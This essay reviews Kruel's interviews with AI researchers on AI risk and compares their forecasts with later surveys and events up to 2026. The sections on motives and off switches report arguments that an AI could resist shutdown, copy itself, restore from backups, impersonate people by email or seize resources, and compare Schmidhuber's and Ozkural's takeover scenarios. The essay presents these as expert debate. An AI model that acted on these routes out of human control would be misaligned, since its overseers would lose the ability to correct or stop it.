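Many respondents criticized the word "provably" in the old question about "provably friendly" AI. Wang compared the idea to asking the Wright brothers for a provably safe aeroplane, or parents for a provably ethical child, before they began. He argued that an AI that learns will behave according to its experience as well as its design, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. He added that only mathematical conclusions can be proved. Hall likened the demand to requiring a DNA-based proof that a baby will never sin, and thought ordinary testing and quality assurance would be enough. Pape said engineers cannot prove any aspect of how even the simplest machines operate, and that air travel would be a lot safer if they could.

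These comparisons treat the word "provably" fairly, but they make the problem look easier than it may be. Engineers made aeroplanes safe by studying crashes, and nobody could study an accident that killed everyone. One reader also thought Hall had set the standard too high. The reader suggested asking instead for proof that the baby would not be a sociopath, reasoning that an AI that occasionally lied but felt something like remorse would be no great worry.

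Orseau said that "a provably friendly AI is a dead AI" and proposed instead proving that the probability of the AI turning unfriendly is below some very small ε. He wasn't sure even this was possible. He worried more about power than intelligence, and illustrated this with a hypothetical. You are walking in empty woods, and a stranger follows you for hours, insults you and won't leave. You have a button that would make him vanish without pain, trace or legal consequence. Orseau guessed that most people would be highly tempted to press it, though far fewer would use a gun. An AI with enough power over people might be in the same position.

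Schmidhuber called attempts at ensuring only provably friendly AIs "doomed" for a different reason. His Gödel machine acts on proofs, so he didn't see proof itself as an obstacle. But he argued that once someone posts workable code that accepts any goal, many users will give it many different goals, and competition for resources will decide which of the resulting AIs prevail. One commenter, jimrandomh, agreed and was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion that nobody should publish such code. Another, loup-vaillant, saw a contradiction, because if takeoff takes hours, the first AI could dominate before a rival exists. That objection holds only if a few hours' lead is enough to take over a large world, which Schmidhuber didn't discuss.

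Yudkowsky had once asked Demski by phone whether he would publish the correct logic for reasoning if he found it. Demski said yes, and that ended any chance of their working together, because Yudkowsky considered the risk too high.

Only Loosemore called proof of safety both "absolutely essential" and "not a difficult task at all". He thought the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had made such a proof impossible for themselves by insisting on the wrong kind of AI, and that a design with unstable motives would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. His case that the problem is easy to solve depends on this last claim, but he gives no argument for it in the interview.

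### Motives and off switches

Hayes saw no reason why a machine should have friendly or unfriendly feelings about people, or any lust for power. He pictured a superintelligent system as an "unworldly boffin" who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone. Uther said his colleagues were working on "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation", and that an off switch would deal with most rebellious machines. Anderson was confident that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the latest one. Ozkural thought a scientific AI could be an ordinary program that solves problems on demand, with no need to act on its own.

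Readers replied that indifference was exactly what they feared. One argued that a system that cares only about answering questions will try to get more computing power and make more of itself when it gets a hard one, unless it is completely cut off from the world. Omohundro makes this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, and it also implies that such a system has a reason to avoid being switched off. Another reader thought that nobody in the second group post except Nilsson seemed to know the paper, and that their extinction estimates therefore carried little information.

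The two sides disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. Hayes said his boffin had no means of changing anything, whereas the readers assumed it could change things and would plan ahead. An off switch is a good safeguard against a system that doesn't plan around it. Orseau thought an AGI might be very hard to lock up or destroy, since it could copy itself, restore itself from backups and send emails in anyone's name. Ozkural trusted obedient programs but was alarmed by independent ones. He thought an AI built to learn as much as possible might take over the solar system to supply its computers, and he doubted that any set of rules would restrain it.

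Kruel called Omohundro's paper circular because it started from a machine that pursues every goal to its logical extreme, whether or not its designers asked for that. He argued that an AI wouldn't automatically value self-protection, just as it wouldn't automatically share human values. One reader answered that designers would want such a machine if they could have it, and that "maximize my company's profits" was a likely goal. Kruel accepted that a perfect maximiser was the ideal in AI research but expected it, if it was possible at all, only after a long line of less dangerous designs. Another reader complained that the paper had no numbers and ignored how heavily a system discounts the future and how it should divide its time between improving itself and getting things done. These are reasonable objections to the claim that every capable AI will have drives like self-protection, but they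 don't rule out someone building one that does.

### Whether safety research was worth doing

More of the experts supported safety research than feared extinction. Nilsson put the chance of extinction at 0.01% but wanted spending to start at "little more" and rise to "vastly" more as AGI approached. Even that chance of killing seven billion people amounts to 700,000 expected deaths. Levesque rated the risk low but said it was always important to watch for risks with any technology. Plaisted wasn't worried but still wanted some kind of ethical system in robots. Loveland thought proving friendliness was impossible but that people should try anyway. Korb considered this the key issue in the ethics of AI and thought research might have to stop if nobody could make a good case for its safety, though he believed no project was close to success.

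Others saw little use in research on AI risk. Rohrer wanted no more money for the problem, and Uther thought a small number of researchers was enough. Hayes and Finin answered no to the old question about provable friendliness, and Anderson answered "not very important" to the easier one about researching risks. Finin and Demski both put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but Demski wanted moderately more of the AI budget to go to safety because almost nobody was working on it. Part of this split may come from the different wording of the questions.

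Several people objected to doing the safety work first. Demski pointed out that designing a safe system includes designing the system itself, which requires some solution to the problem of intelligence. Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". A reader replied that one can study a range of designs, check that they are safe and only then build within that range. Legg still wanted much more money for work on AI risk, but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He thought the serious study of AI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI in their lifetimes, and feared that by then companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

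## How the answers compare with later surveys and with events

Kruel almost certainly took two of his questions from an existing survey. In January 2011, five months before his first interview, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled the audience of a conference on machine intelligence. They asked for a 10/50/90 forecast in exactly the words of the question Legg answered, and their question about milestones that would put human-level AI within five years is the same as Kruel's. But *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) also defined a human-level machine as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Hayes and Bentley might have objected to this definition, but Kruel left it out, so his respondents had to guess what he meant.

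### Surveys with a defined sample

Sandberg and Bostrom got 35 forms back, from about 41% of the audience. They also asked how likely IBM's Watson was to beat the human champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won.

*How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports when 21 people at a 2009 conference for AGI researchers expected AI to pass a Turing test, pass the exams of a nine-year-old and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. They disagreed about the order of these milestones, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, and imagining an extra $100 billion of funding moved their dates by only a few years. A commenter on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* recalled that the forecasts peaked within the researchers' own careers and then fell off quickly. The commenter suspected that the researchers assumed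 nobody else's approach would work if their own failed.

In 2012 and 2013, just after Kruel's main interviews, Müller and Bostrom conducted the largest survey of the period, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They approached 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They avoided the term "human-level" because people tend to resist it, and asked instead about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is close to Nilsson's employment test, and the most-cited authors gave the same year as Nilsson, 2050, for a 50% chance.

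Starting in 2016, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much more demanding standard than Kruel's four skills.

| Survey | Forecasts | Response rate | What the AI had to do | Median 10% / 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Unknown | Pass a Turing test | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 |
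| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | About 41% | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 20 | Unknown | Varied | 2025 / 2035 / 2070 |
| Four groups, 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | Most professions | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |
| Conference authors, 2022 | 461 | 17% | Every task | 2029 / 2060 / 2288 |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 1,714 | 15% | Every task | 2027 / 2047 / 2186 |

Kruel's 50% year is the earliest of the six. The larger samples also make his gap between AGI researchers and everyone else look exaggerated. The two medians in his group posts were 52 years apart, but one group had only four people. Müller and Bostrom had 55 respondents in the Greek association and the most-cited group combined. Both groups gave a median of 2050, only ten years later than the AGI conference attendees' 2040.

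Because Müller and Bostrom had a defined sample, they knew that 71 of the 100 most-cited authors had not replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus let them quote his refusal, which called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Some of Kruel's anonymous experts had made similar complaints. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates. They acknowledged that three answers were too few to settle this, and the 25 who still did not answer may well have agreed with Dreyfus.

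The survey also let respondents tick "never", which would have fit Hayes's view. Of the 170 respondents, 28 ticked it for a 90% chance, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the median, which was 2075. Including them would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the other 142 answers, so 2075 is too early as a summary of what respondents thought. The 50% median would hardly change, because only seven people ticked "never" there. Bostrom himself thought that a 10% chance of no such machine by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low.

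On takeoff, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human standard, and a 75% chance within thirty. Respondents were much more pessimistic about risk than Kruel's experts, most of whom put extinction at 1% or less if they gave a figure. The mean probability of an "existential catastrophe" was 18%, ranging from 6% in the Greek association to 24% at the AGI conferences. However, a few high answers can pull up a mean, and existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. Respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have discouraged zeros.

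Oddly, the dates did not come closer as AI improved. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, AI Impacts' median was still twelve years later than Kruel's. The higher bar explains some of this, and so does the sample, since most authors at these conferences were not trying to build AGI. Müller and Bostrom mention an old suspicion that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people are asked. Kruel's median was 23 years ahead, and the 2023 median was 24.

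Wording also affects the answers in the big surveys. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that respondents in 2016 rated AI research as the hardest occupation to automate, at 80 years, yet put the automation of all jobs 125 years away. Similarly, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance that every task can be automated by 2047, but does not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The 69-year gap between these descriptions of nearly the same thing is wider than the gap between Kruel's two groups. Researchers can also misstate a definition afterwards. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) said his own survey was about AI that surpasses people "in nearly all respects", but the survey question was about matching a typical human's performance in most professions.

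Kruel's interviews give named experts' reasons for their views, which the surveys lack. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most, 40% of respondents chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science. Nilsson told Kruel in January 2012 that Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins were on the right track with their work on deep networks that learn. This was probably the best technical judgement in the series, since deep learning took over the field within a few years. Reasons also matter more than survey results to the argument about risk. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled his colleagues to rebut Bostrom, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, argued that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained the problem, not because of its survey data.

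### Later uses of the interviews

Wang's 2030 and Nilsson's 2050 were estimates of different events, but they look like estimates of the same event in MIRI's dataset of AI predictions. AI Impacts published eleven of the answers on extinction, which it called an arbitrary selection, and concluded that most respondents found extinction implausible. Most did, but the selection omits the two highest figures, Loveland's 95% and Legg's 5% to 50%.

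Scott Alexander made the opposite selection in 2015, when he listed worried experts in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* to answer the claim that no real expert in the field was concerned. Legg and Schmidhuber are both on the list. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quotes his criteria, which were that each person had to be prestigious and have made strong statements supporting the idea of a near-term singularity or of extreme risk. Such a list shows that worried experts exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Kruel's series is better evidence on that, despite its faults, because he published Hayes's answers as readily as Legg's.

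In his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, Scott Alexander wrote that Legg had said in interviews that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power" and "the number one risk for this century". The phrase about risk is almost exactly what Legg told Kruel, but the one about absolute power is not in Kruel's interview. It comes from Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis.

### The milestones

Levesque expected human-level AI within five years of AI matching the reading comprehension of a ten-year-old. In 2016, Alexander still wrote in the *Superintelligence FAQ* that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. According to a later editor's note, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, outscored 89% of people on the SAT, the law school admission test and the bar exam. AI therefore passed Levesque's milestone by 2023, and his answer implies human-level AI by 2028.

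Finin named a "well constructed, open ended" Turing test. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. Finin might have wanted a longer test. But he gave human-level AI only a 10% chance by 2032, so he can't have given a machine much more than a 10% chance of passing his test by 2027.

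Loveland's tentative milestone was a "pure" learning program that could win at Jeopardy. Watson did not qualify, because engineers had built it for the quiz. Language models learn from general text and answer such clues easily. Yet Loveland thought full replacements for humans were more than a century away, so either his milestone was too easy or his date was much too late. Dyer had complained that Watson could not read a children's story and explain what the characters wanted, but today's models can do this too.

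Pape would have been impressed by robots that beat professional footballers, but none have. The organisers of RoboCup, the main robot football competition, are aiming for the middle of the century. Cohen anticipated this difference in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, where he argued that a narrow area of science would be easier for a machine than the common sense a home-help robot needs. His view of Foldit has held up less well, since DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without any volunteers.

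Anderson gave a 10% chance by 2014, 50% by 2018 and 90% by 2022 that a program would understand language as well as a 14-year-old. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later, so by ordinary standards her median was a few years early, but the systems arrived just about within her range. But she wrote "Understand" with a capital letter and might not accept that these systems do it.

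A LessWrong reader who answered Kruel's questions under the Schmidhuber interview gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2050. The reader considered it a huge milestone for a program to generate pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people, which then seemed "impossibly distant". Image generators could do this about a dozen years later.

### The four skills in December 2026

In his final wording, Kruel set the standard as AI that matched or beat people, "perhaps unevenly", at the four named skills. AI has met this standard in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained in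 "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" (November 2026).

The evidence on programming is nearly as strong. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the top university programming contest of 2025, while the best human team solved eleven ("OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest", The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic described how dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days ("Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2", November 2026). Uther had said that the hard part of automatic programming was specifying what one wanted, and people still do most of that.

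AI's ability in science and engineering is open to dispute. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in "AI in Science: Early Insights", surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. This fits Cohen's expectation that AI would be a very useful assistant for "another few decades". About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. Hall had predicted that experiments would be a bottleneck. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Much of science and engineering is open-ended, unlike most of mathematics and programming.

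Someone who reads "perhaps unevenly" generously could therefore say that AI met Kruel's definition in 2026, while someone who requires an AI that can run a laboratory or build a bridge could say that it has not. Of the thirteen people whose full forecasts are listed earlier, seven, including Legg, Wang and Demski, had by then passed their 10% year but not their 50% year, so on the generous reading AI reached human level somewhat earlier than they expected. Rohrer, Finin, Nilsson and Korb had all put the chance of this happening by 2026 below 10%, although Nilsson was forecasting the automation of 80% of jobs, which has not happened. On the strict reading, Loosemore clearly did worst, since he was 90% sure of human-level AI by 2025.

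Even a clear outcome would not show that any of these forecasts was right or wrong. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, and checking that takes many forecasts of different events. The twenty forecasts Kruel collected all concern the same event, so they provide only one outcome to check.

An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Anderson gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2026, and Korb gave well under 10%. If it has arrived, Anderson gave that outcome more than five times the probability Korb did. If it hasn't, Korb gave that outcome the higher probability, but less than twice Anderson's.

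There is better evidence on whether experts in general expect AI too soon, as Plaisted and Loveland believed. Müller reports that a study of five famous predictions found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. But famous predictions are not typical, and when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, most expected AI to take at least fifty years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

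Recent forecasters have also erred on the late side. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. These results count against the rule that AI always takes longer than people think, but they don't show that Korb's 2200 is wrong, because the forecasts were of test scores and revenue over a short period.

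### What interviewees said later

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was keeping his prediction for human-level AI unchanged, as a log-normal distribution (one with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. If the distribution is measured from that day, this mean and mode imply a 90% chance of human-level AI by about 2036. Earlier that year he had told Kruel 2050 for the same probability. He seems to have been much more certain about the middle of his forecast than about its spread.

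He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned, and would solve simple problems, including new ones. After eight years, a LessWrong reader judged that rudimentary versions of each ability existed separately but that nobody had combined them. Others later suggested Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Gato came more than two years late and couldn't process sound, but the forecast was impressively close for one made before the deep learning boom.

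After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Legg declined a follow-up interview for LessWrong because the company was not talking to the media. One question was whether his view of the risk had changed, and his later actions suggest it had not changed much. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

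Schmidhuber told the Guardian in May 2023 that people should not fear AI, that nobody could stop its development, and that nearly all research on it aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. This is more cheerful than his answer to Kruel about competition among AIs, though he hadn't sounded alarmed then either. Demski moved the other way, later joining MIRI as a researcher despite his low estimate of the risk and his disagreement with Yudkowsky over publishing.
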